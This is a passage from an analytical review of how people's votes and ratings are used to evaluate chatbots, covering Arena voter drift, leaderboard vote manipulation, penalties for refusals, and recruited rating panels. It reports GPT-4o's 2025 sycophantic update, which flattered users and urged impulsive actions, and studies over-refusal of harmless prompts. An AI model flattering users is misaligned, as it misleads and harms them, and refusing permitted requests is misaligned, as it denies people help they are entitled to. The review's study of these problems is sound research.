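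Automatic moderation tools give a rough substitute. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), they came from people who agreed to share them between April 2023 and May 2024. The paper that analyzes the collection, *WildChat* (2024), reports that a moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in it. The same tool flagged 0.16% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that people had chosen to post online, and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes partly from Arena. The LMSYS-Chat-1M figure is based on a sample of 1,000, so sampling error alone could put the true rate between about 2% and 4%, but it matches the 3% that Chiang and colleagues reported for Arena.

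These figures don't show whether Arena attracts people who enjoy provoking chatbots, which would make its prompts unusually risky. The rate in WildChat was twice as high as in Arena, but WildChat is no better a sample of the public. Its researchers offered free access to ChatGPT in return for the data, and *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) points out that this mainly drew people comfortable with that kind of interface. People who post their conversations on ShareGPT, on the other hand, have an obvious reason to leave out the embarrassing ones.

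The gap between 0.16% and 6.05% is large enough to reverse a result. The cautious model in the previous section won 52% of decided votes on ordinary prompts and 8% on sensitive ones. If the flagged messages were the sensitive ones, it would win 51.9% of votes with ShareGPT's mix, 50.6% with LMSYS-Chat-1M's and 49.3% with WildChat's. Nobody has shown which of these mixes is closest to how most people use AI.

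Flagged messages are also an imperfect guide to harmful requests. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual. A moderation tool of this kind is likely to flag an explicit story about two fictional adults and miss a politely worded question about how to get into someone else's email account. The flagged share therefore measures how often people write certain kinds of text, whereas a safety evaluation needs to measure how often they ask for help that could do harm.

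### How voters became harder to please

On an open platform, the prompts and the voters change, and people can also change their minds about what counts as a good answer. Chen and colleagues' main result, described in the previous section, was that voters judged the same pairs of models more harshly over time. Their method matters to anyone comparing results from different years.

Chen and colleagues relied on models that stay the same. Some companies publish dated versions, such as gpt-4-0314, and promise not to alter them, and developers who release a model's weights can't change the copies others have already downloaded. The researchers analyzed 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of such models and estimated that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. They gave each pair its own baseline, so only changes within a pair could affect this estimate.

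The rise in "both are bad" votes is visible without a statistical model. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the "both are bad" share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

This trend doesn't appear in Arena's overall figures. Voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although models improved so much in between that a typical one from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start. The rate barely changed because higher standards roughly offset the better answers.

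Chen and colleagues tested other explanations for the rise. To see whether people had started asking harder questions, they looked only at easy, single-turn prompts in English, where the rise was still 1.30 points a month. To see whether companies had changed how they ran a model without changing the model itself, they looked at models whose answers stayed about the same length, and the rise was 1.16 points. Excluding the 5% of votes logged as involving a refusal left a rise of 1.60 points, so a growing dislike of refusals can't be the main cause. They also went through 56 changes to the voting page's code and still found a rise of 1.03 points when they looked only at the periods between changes.

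The rise in "both are bad" votes most likely comes from the voters. Besides the rise within individual voters described earlier, the share of these votes rose by 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair of models more than a month apart. Newcomers' first recorded votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived. Seeing one strong model didn't make people harsher in the next battle. Chen and colleagues think standards rise slowly as people get used to better AI in general, although their data can't distinguish higher expectations from greater skill at spotting mistakes.

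The direction of the trend is well supported, but its size is less certain. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair that had been on the site for only about two months, so the long-term rise is estimated by combining many short-term ones. Among the few pairs with at least six months of votes, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

The ranking was more stable. The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one model or the other, while the share of ties stayed the same. The stronger model's share of decided votes was flat over seven and a half months in 2024, with a 95% interval for the change from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 1.9 points. The share was less steady in 2023, when few people were voting and the set of early models was small, and at one point it was 9.4 points below its starting level.

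A verdict such as "acceptable" or "bad" therefore depends on when it was given. If a company finds that users rejected 15% of its chatbot's answers in 2023 and 23% in 2024, the chatbot may not have changed. Chen and colleagues found that 17 of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes appeared to get significantly worse. The same problem affects safety research that asks people whether an answer is too cautious or too risky, because their idea of "too cautious" may also change. Testing the same unchanged models in both years would help separate changes in the chatbot from changes in users' standards.

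Lower rejection rates are just as hard to interpret. In Caoui's figures for English battles, "both are bad" fell from 18.8% of votes in the summer of 2024 to 11.4% in the spring and summer of 2025. Voters may have stopped raising their standards, or new models may have improved faster than those standards rose. Arena's redesigned website, launched on May 27, 2025, partway through the second period, may also have affected the votes.

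Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to the drift, but not immune. If a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the drift makes models look more alike. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of the decided votes. It leads by 76 rating points when 65% of votes are decided but by only 58 when half are, even though voters who choose a winner prefer it equally often in both cases.

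### Manipulated votes

Some votes don't reflect anyone's opinion of the answers. A company or its fans could try to push a model up the leaderboard, and hiding the models' names only partly prevents this. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could tell with more than 95% accuracy which model had written an answer, and then vote for the model they wanted to promote whenever it appeared. In an offline copy of Arena, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

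The copy lacked the real site's defenses, which already included bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. The researchers worked with Arena's developers to add further measures, including logins and CAPTCHAs. They concluded that the defenses make an attack much more expensive.

Arena's founding paper describes an early method for finding suspicious voters. It compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models and flags people whose choices are too unusual overall. Chiang and colleagues tested it on 25 users who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves, for instance by writing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the 25 users in the first group and one of the ordinary users.

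Filters that flag unusual voting records can also change the mix of honest voters. Someone who sincerely prefers cautious answers will have an unusual record on a site where most people don't. Requiring a login may put off people who don't want their name attached to a sensitive question. These drawbacks are reasonable if the measures keep out fraud, but they affect whose opinions are counted.

### Whether developers can fit Arena's crowd

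A developer can gain an advantage without fake votes by training a model to suit Arena's real voters. Singh and colleagues argue that large companies are well placed to do this. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends it, so the companies whose models appear most often learn the most about what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. Many prompts recur from one month to the next, so a company can use past data to predict much of what its model will be tested on.

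Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Singh and colleagues say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than they expected. That doesn't make their figures wrong, but it is a reason to read Arena's answer alongside them. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that the critics had put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about definitions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for models whose code and weights are both open and 29.7% for those with only open weights, a total of 38.6%.

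To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative increase of 112%, is the result that attracted attention.

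LMArena replied that this was not a result about Arena, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts and no people voted on it. That is correct. Singh and colleagues answer that rankings on Arena-Hard have a 98.6% correlation with those on Arena. Their answer is only partly convincing, because a test can rank ordinary models well and still exaggerate the progress of a model that has trained on very similar prompts.

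It is also unclear whether the copies learned to suit Arena or became better chatbots in general. Singh and colleagues favor the first explanation because scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% and 65.9% with it. But training that makes a chatbot's answers more helpful wouldn't necessarily raise its exam scores. Testing the copies on open-ended prompts from people who don't use Arena would have distinguished better between the two explanations.

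The other main criticism concerns private testing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased versions from Meta on Arena before it released its Llama 4 models. To show that a developer could benefit from luck by publishing only the better of two scores, they entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models fell between them on the leaderboard. LMArena answered that the two scores were within each other's margin of error and that its testing rules had been public since March 2024. It dismissed the critics' simulation, which showed much larger gains, saying they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

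New votes remove the benefit of luck, as LMArena argued when it put the boost at about 11 points, but they work less well when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, and these scored 1,097 and 1,059. Some of that gap may be noise, but a developer who tests enough versions will tend to find the one that Arena's voters like best, whether because it writes better code, uses more bullet points or refuses less often. LMArena considers this a good thing because it helps companies identify their best models, which is true for a developer whose customers resemble Arena's visitors. For everyone else, new votes from the same crowd can't correct the score, because that crowd really does prefer the chosen version.

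## What user votes show about refusals and flattery

A developer that releases whichever version Arena's voters prefer has a reason to make its models refuse less. Voters don't see many refusals, but those they do see lose heavily. This isn't enough to conclude that users dislike safety measures, because a voter who wanted an answer could mark down a refusal for several other reasons.

### How Pasch identified refusals

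Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how Arena's voters treat refusals, using a public set of 57,477 model battles from 2023 and 2024. Pasch kept the 49,938 battles that had a single prompt. In longer conversations, voters may have reworded the request or tried to trick a model into complying, which would make the final vote harder to interpret.

Pasch sorted the answers into five types: normal answers, ethical refusals, technical refusals, ethical disclaimers and technical disclaimers. In a disclaimer, the model states a reservation but still attempts the task. An ethical disclaimer might say that the model doesn't encourage gambling, then supply the betting formula the visitor wanted. A technical disclaimer might say that the model can't predict Real Madrid's lineup, then suggest a likely one. An answer that turns down the request but offers something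 else counts as a refusal. If a refusal gives both ethical and technical reasons, Pasch classes it as ethical.

To find enough examples, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", then hand-labeled 3,500 answers from the matching battles. Pasch trained a classifier on most of these answers, and it matched the hand labels 88% of the time on answers it had not seen. The classifier then labeled all 99,876 answers in the 49,938 battles. To check the hand labels, Pasch had GPT-4 Turbo label the same 3,500 answers. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pasch reviewed 50 of the disagreements and upheld the human label in 49, which is reassuring but not an independent check.

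The classifier's mistakes probably make refusals look more popular than they are. Normal answers outnumbered ethical refusals 33 to 1, so if the classifier had wrongly labeled just 0.3% of normal answers as ethical refusals, those answers would make up about a tenth of the ethical refusal group. Normal answers win 36% of the time, so the mislabeled ones alone would add more than three percentage points to the apparent win rate of ethical refusals.

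### How often refusals win

The table shows Pasch's results. The last column gives a regression estimate of how much each type of answer changes the win rate compared with a normal answer. The regression holds constant which two models are competing, the other model's type of answer, the length of both answers and how closely each matches the wording of the prompt.

| Type of answer | Share of answers | Win | Loss | Tie | Win rate against a normal answer | Estimated change in win rate |
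|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% | −7 points |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% | −10 points |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% | −21 points |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% | −37 points |

These win rates include ties in the total, which is why even normal answers win only 36% of the time. Ethical refusals win about 14% of the votes that aren't ties.

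Ethical refusals win half as often against normal answers as they do overall, so a disproportionate share of their wins must come from battles in which the other model also refused or hedged. This probably also explains why the regression's 37-point penalty is larger than the 28-point gap between the raw win rates of 36% and 8%.

Longer ethical refusals won more often. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with a win rate nine points higher, and a similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the prompt went with a rise of 1.6 points. Pasch concludes that models should explain themselves and engage with the request instead of using a stock apology. The advice is sensible, but models may write longer refusals for different kinds of requests, so length may not explain the whole difference.

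### What refusals cost on the leaderboard

Pasch's regression also allows a rough calculation of what refusals do to a model's score. If a tie counts as half a win, a model's adjusted win rate is

win rate + ½ × tie rate = ½ × (1 + win rate − loss rate)

An ethical refusal lowers the win rate by 37.5 percentage points and raises the loss rate by 32, so it lowers the adjusted win rate by half of 69.5, or about 34.8 points. Now suppose two models are equally good, but one never refuses. The other model's adjusted win rate against it is

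50% − (share of prompts refused × 34.8%)

A model that refuses 2.7% of prompts, the average in Pasch's data, gets 49.1% and trails by about 6 rating points. A model that refuses 10% gets 46.5% and trails by about 24. For comparison, Arena estimated the boost from private testing at 11 points.

The raw rates in the table give smaller losses of about 4 and 16 points. Both calculations assume that the rival answers whatever the model refuses. If the two models refuse the same prompts, neither gains an advantage. The loss also depends on the mix of prompts.

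Arena's leaderboard has offered a category called "exclude refusal", which ranks models without the battles in which one of them refused. No published comparison of this ranking with the ordinary one appears to exist, and the category doesn't appear in Arena's changelog for July 2025 to October 2026. Arena has released the history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, which may make the comparison possible. The rough calculation suggests that a model that refuses 10% of prompts would gain about 18 points on one that refuses 2.7%. That would be enough to reorder closely matched models but not to move a weak model to the top ranks.

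However, a ranking that leaves out refusals doesn't measure safety. It would treat a model that refused half of all requests, including those for soup recipes, the same as one that refused only requests for help with a crime, because neither would be penalized for refusing. The ranking would also cover only the prompts each model answered.

LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the Arena leaderboard, introduced *style control*, which keeps all the battles but adjusts the scores for the length of the answers and for their headings, bold text and lists. Refusals are usually short, so this should make up for some of the votes a cautious model lost for brevity, but not for those it lost for failing to help. Arena could add a similar adjustment for refusals, but it would then have to decide whether a refusal is style, like bold text, or part of what voters should be judging.

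### Whether voters object to safety

Over-refusal could explain part of the penalty. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, and 70% were not flagged as unsafe. Many of these prompts were about things like lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Voters who mark down a lecture about a harmless joke are objecting to something safety researchers would also consider a mistake.

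Ethical refusals did somewhat better when the tool flagged the prompt, winning 11% of battles compared with 7% for the rest. With 796 flagged prompts and 1,859 unflagged ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But by this measure, over-refusal explains little of the penalty, because even refusals on flagged prompts won far less often than normal answers, which won 36% of the time.

The measure is poor, though, because the moderation tool's mistakes blur any difference between justified and unjustified refusals. The comparison also doesn't account for the other answer. Competing models probably refuse flagged prompts more often, which would make a refusal more likely to win even if voters were no more sympathetic to it. Pasch's breakdown by type of harm can't resolve this, because it gives identical results for several categories.

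Voters may also dislike refusals because they don't get an answer. Technical refusals, which have nothing to do with safety, still lower the win rate by 21 points, more than half the penalty for ethical refusals. The larger penalty for ethical refusals may partly reflect annoyance at being judged, as Pasch suggests, but technical refusals are also more often correct. For example, if no model can look up today's gold price, a refusal may deserve to beat a made-up figure.

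The results for disclaimers are harder to explain by a dislike of safety. An ethical disclaimer contains the same sort of moral reservation as a refusal, but a response with one loses only 7 points, slightly less than a response with a technical disclaimer. If voters objected to moral language, ethical disclaimers should do clearly worse than technical ones. Voters seem to tolerate a moral reservation, such as a sentence about the dangers of gambling, as long as the response also gives the formula.

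### Refusals without a second answer

A battle is an unusually harsh test of a refusal because the other model has often answered the request on the same screen. The visitor can vote against the refusal and still use that answer. Someone talking to a single chatbot has no second answer to use, so they might react more mildly.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied ordinary one-model chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M and a later release of WildChat, the two collections described in the previous section. Because chatbot output is partly random, the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared such conversations, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the prompts, to estimate how much a refusal changes the chance that the user sends another message.

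Kireyev made 19 estimates, each for one model in one set of conversations, and 13 were precise enough to use. In seven of the 13, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The method can't measure the effect of refusals for the strictest models, since it needs conversations in which the model gave an answer. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky prompts, which left too few answers for a reliable comparison.

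Adjusting for prompts greatly changed some results. For Koala-13b, another early chatbot, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap fell to 3 points after adjustment and was no longer distinguishable from zero. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue no matter how the chatbot replies, so a simple comparison overstates the effect of refusals.

Kireyev points out that Pasch made no causal adjustment of this kind. The criticism is fair, but it matters less for battles than for one-model chats, because in a battle the same person judges two answers to the same prompt. A prompt that tends to end conversations can't by itself explain why a refusal lost to the other answer.

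We also can't tell from these figures exactly how much the second answer adds to the penalty, because continuing a conversation is different from being satisfied with it. Someone may leave because they got what they needed, or stay because they are determined to get around a refusal. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a refusal appeared to raise the chance of another message by 8 points, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a fall. When users wrote something after a refusal, 78% of their messages repeated or escalated the request. Of all the follow-up messages, 41% were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused.

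Kireyev found that the same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points per refusal in a general sample of conversations but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the penalty for a refusal depends partly on a model's users. The prompts in the two samples also differed, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the users from the effect of their requests. Either way, the penalty found among one group of users shouldn't be applied to another without checking.

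People who see only one answer still dislike blunt refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared several ways of responding to a request in a study with about 480 participants. Direct refusals drew the worst reactions. Reactions to partial compliance, which gives general information but leaves out details someone could act on, came closest to those for a full answer. This fits Kireyev's finding that short refusals by one version of GPT-4 Turbo lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 16.6 percentage points, and long ones by 9.6. Showing two answers together, as Arena does, may increase the penalty for refusing, but it isn't the only cause.

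### Why a requester's vote is limited evidence

Everyone in Pasch's data judged a reply to their own request, so the votes are poor evidence about what people in general think a chatbot should do.

People may also support a rule and still resent it when it applies to them. *Let Them Down Easy!* asked participants what chatbots should refuse to do, and their answers included requests that would lead a model to promote illegal activities or cause physical harm. But participants in the same study reacted badly to flat refusals.

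Pasch acknowledges that Arena's voters chose to take part and that their votes don't record reasons. The most direct way to test whether people dislike safety measures would be to show the same pairs of answers to people who didn't write the prompts and ask which answer the chatbot should have given. If they also preferred the answers that complied with clearly harmful requests, it would be much more reasonable to say that people dislike safety measures. If they preferred the refusals, the penalty for refusing on Arena would mostly reflect the voters' own interest in getting an answer.

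### How refusals affect which models people use

Expecting a refusal can also lead people to drop a request or take it to another chatbot. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, a study done at the London School of Economics, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena's votes to model how people decide whether to write a risky prompt and which AI model gives the best response, given that a model might refuse.

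Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refused more often. This let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If a regulator made every model follow the same moderation policy, open-source models would lose that advantage and the market could become more concentrated.

Suppose 90% of requests are safe, and the stronger of two models attracts 80% of them. It refuses many risky requests and attracts only 30% of those, so its overall share is 75%. If both models had to follow the same rules and the stronger one also attracted 80% of risky requests, its share would rise to 80%.

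The argument is plausible, but the market shares are predictions based on votes. Visitors in a battle don't pick the models, pay for them or see their names before voting. Real customers care about price and reputation, and many use whatever their employer provides. The result is more useful as a warning about interpreting votes. An open-source model may win votes from people who make risky requests because stricter models refuse them, even if its answers are worse.

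It also gives one reason the mix of prompts may change when models change. If leading models refused fewer requests, more people might make risky ones. A developer that used last year's prompts to predict the effect of a new refusal policy could then be wrong.

### Votes on newer models

Pasch's figures describe models that are now at least two years old, and nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of votes on refusals by models from 2025 or 2026. A researcher could partly update the figures by running the original study's refusal classifier, which Pasch has published, on the 2025 battles that LMArena released. The classifier would need testing on newer models, which may phrase their refusals differently.

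Kireyev's study includes some later models, but it measures whether people continue chatting, not how they vote. For GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, a refusal reduced the chance of continuing by an estimated 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 0.3. Among versions of GPT-4, the estimated loss fell from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 13.4 for the November version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. The refusals may have become less irritating, or the versions may have had different users. The trend is a good reason not to assume that the penalty Pasch found has stayed the same.

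Refusals have also become harder to define. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, separate classifiers screened prompts for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI model engineering. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, flagged prompts never reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Developers using the Claude Fable 5 API got a refusal unless they had turned on a similar fallback.

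The same prompt, sent to what is labeled as the same model, can therefore produce a refusal on one site and a helpful answer on another. If a voting site used the fallback, people would judge Claude Opus 4.8's answer, but their votes would count toward Claude Fable 5's score. Without the fallback, they would judge a refusal that Claude Fable 5 had not written. Researchers running a new study of refusals would need to record whether the site used the fallback, or they could mistake a change in the setup for a change in users' attitudes.

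### GPT-4o and the appeal of flattery

Votes that discourage refusals can also encourage a model to agree too readily. The best-documented case comes from ChatGPT, not Arena. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

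OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers and make the model more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

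Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

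The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

As with the refusal votes, people were judging replies to their own messages, usually soon after reading them. Someone who asks whether to quit their job tonight may give an enthusiastic yes a thumbs-up long before finding out whether it was good advice. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

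The thumbs-up button may not have been the only cause, however. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode also doesn't prove that experts are better judges than users. The expert testers didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's monitoring after the release included user feedback, so users may have helped expose the problem that the earlier trial had missed.

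OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good. Those changes address the main failure, which was treating users' approval as evidence that the model was serving them well. The company also planned to let volunteers try some new versions early and give feedback. This may catch problems sooner, but the volunteers are another self-selected group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that no single default personality could suit them all.

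## Panels recruited to represent a population

A developer who tests a model on volunteers learns only what those volunteers like. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by recruiting participants and recording who they are. Three large projects have done this while letting participants write their own prompts: PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024); HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026); and SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard described in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (Scale AI, 2025).

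| | PRISM | HUMAINE | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 23,404 | Total not given |
| Location | Born in 75 countries | US and UK | Worldwide |
| Reward | £9 an hour | £9 an hour | Free use of AI models |
| Models | 21 | 28 | 13 at launch |
| Prompts | Open, about values, or about a controversy | Any topic, at least three messages | Whatever the user was already chatting about |
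| Verdict | A score for each of up to four answers | Model A, model B or a tie, on five questions | Left, right, both good or both bad |

### How PRISM's instructions changed the prompts

Kirk and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, which finds paid participants for research. In the UK and the US, they took samples of 300 people matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere they ran 33 separate national studies, so that no region would dominate. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

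Each participant was supposed to hold six conversations in late 2023. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, such as work, religion or family, and two had to be about something that divides people in their community or country. Participants rated the models' first answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and then continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers told the models to keep answers under about 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

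The instructions had a large effect on what people asked. Without a set topic, participants tended to ask about popular culture, recipes and travel. When asked about their values, they brought up relationships, job searches and religion. When asked for a controversy, they brought up abortion, gender identity and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The same people wrote all three sets of prompts, so a sentence or two of instructions can change the mix of prompts even when the participants stay the same.

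Participants' demographics had less effect than their instructions on what they discussed. With the instructions held constant, 11% of the estimated links between a group and a topic were statistically significant, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But the groups' topics overlapped a great deal. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked some version of "Does God exist?"

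### How far PRISM's ranking moved

The models in PRISM date from 2023, so its overall ranking is out of date, but the way the ranking changed with the type of conversation and the raters' region is still informative. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did very well on controversial topics but not in open conversations, and Claude 2 did the opposite. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa.

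The regional results need caution because a model could move several places in Asia or Africa by chance. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 participants produced very unstable rankings, with little difference among the top ten models. The UK and US samples left only about 900 people to cover the rest of the world, so some regional samples can't have been much larger than 100.

The researchers also compared their ranking with Arena's, using the 14 models that both had tested and the same number of battles for each pair. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7b did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include Arena's larger share of coding and practical tasks, the greater diversity of PRISM's participants, and the incentives of paid work. PRISM's 50-word limit probably mattered too, since it removes the advantage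 of models that write long, well-organized answers. Because the two evaluations differ in all these ways, nobody can tell from this comparison how much of the change came from who voted.

Paid participants in PRISM rated answers containing a stock refusal phrase about 9 points lower out of 100, after adjustment for length and formatting. The direction matches Pasch's result for Arena. However, the phrases included "I don't hold personal opinions", so some of these refusals were models declining to take sides on abortion rather than refusing to help with a crime.

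The 9-point drop in scores is better evidence that participants disliked refusals than another figure from the same analysis. When at least one model refused, participants chose a model that hadn't refused 73% of the time. But if one of four models refuses, a person choosing at random will pick one of the other three 75% of the time. The 73% would be evidence of a dislike of refusals only if two or more models often refused together, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened.

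Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew small samples of US participants, let each sample pick its favorite model, and checked how other participants had rated that model. Samples of 10 people were more likely than samples of 100 to pick a model that suited the whole group badly, and samples of men tended to pick worse models for the whole group than mixed samples did. Samples of 100 white participants picked models with higher average ratings than mixed samples of the same size did, but non-white participants were worse off.

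With a recruited panel, researchers can also find the same people again, which Arena's public data don't allow. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants in September 2025. The share who used AI models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92% agreed that the description of ideal AI behavior they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted. This is consistent with the evidence that Arena's voters became harder to please, because people can keep the same ideals and still expect a model to come closer to meeting them.

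*PRISM-X* also shows how noisy a single judgment is. Participants scored and ranked four models after talking to them. They ranked their highest-scoring model first in only 68.8% of cases, although they gave both verdicts on the same conversations in the same sitting.

### HUMAINE and the differences between age groups

HUMAINE is much larger. Prolific, which runs it, sells access to recruited participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that these participants produce better evaluations than volunteers. Petrova and colleagues at Prolific divided the US and UK populations into 22 overlapping groups by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each group.

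Participants picked a topic and typed into a single box, which sent each message to two unnamed models. After at least three messages, they compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, ethics and safety, and then chose an overall winner. The researchers fitted one score per model with adjustments for each group, and reweighted the groups to match census data.

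Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided participants more than anything else the researchers measured. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among British people of that age, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among people aged 55 and over.

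Some of these differences must be noise. With about 2,200 comparisons per group spread over 28 models, each model appears roughly 160 times, which leaves a simple win rate uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction. The statistical model reduces this uncertainty by sharing information between groups, but can't remove it. Still, the groups were similar in size, so noise alone should have moved ranks by about the same amount for age, ethnicity and politics. The finding that age matters more is therefore fairly convincing, though the smaller differences between ethnic and political groups may be largely chance.

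It is less clear that older and younger people want different things from the same answer. Participants chose their own topics, and the statistical model has no term for topic, so differences in taste are confounded with differences in what people asked, as they are on Arena.

Reweighting also can't make up for a small sample. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, a 2026 reanalysis, used HUMAINE votes on 15 of the models. One ethnic group had cast 14,266 of those votes and another only 1,392. Census weights can give the group with fewer votes its proper share of the result, but the estimate of its opinions remains much less certain.

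Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* gives later results, with data through June 2026. The project now includes 51 models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leads. The number of participants, 23,707, has barely changed. Either people who had already taken part cast most of the newer votes, or the two documents count participants differently.

The update reports that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge, and that some models rank three or four places higher in one country than in the other. DeepSeek's models do better in the US, for example, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models do better in the UK. The two findings are compatible. If 52% of Americans and 48% of British people preferred model A to model B, knowing someone's country would barely help predict their vote, but A would lead by 14 rating points in the US and trail by 14 in the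 UK. Among closely matched models, that is enough to move a model several places.

A company choosing one chatbot for a whole country should therefore look at that country's results, but group results are a poor guide to what any one person will like.

### What frequent ties mean for a safety ranking

Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of HUMAINE's comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become about equally safe, or that open conversations may rarely give people anything to judge safety by.

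The topics favor the second explanation. The most common subjects after health were sports, technology, cooking and the arts. If two models both give a sensible recipe for lasagna, a tie on safety is the right answer, but it doesn't show how either would respond to a request for help poisoning someone. The tie rate is therefore poor evidence that the models are equally safe.

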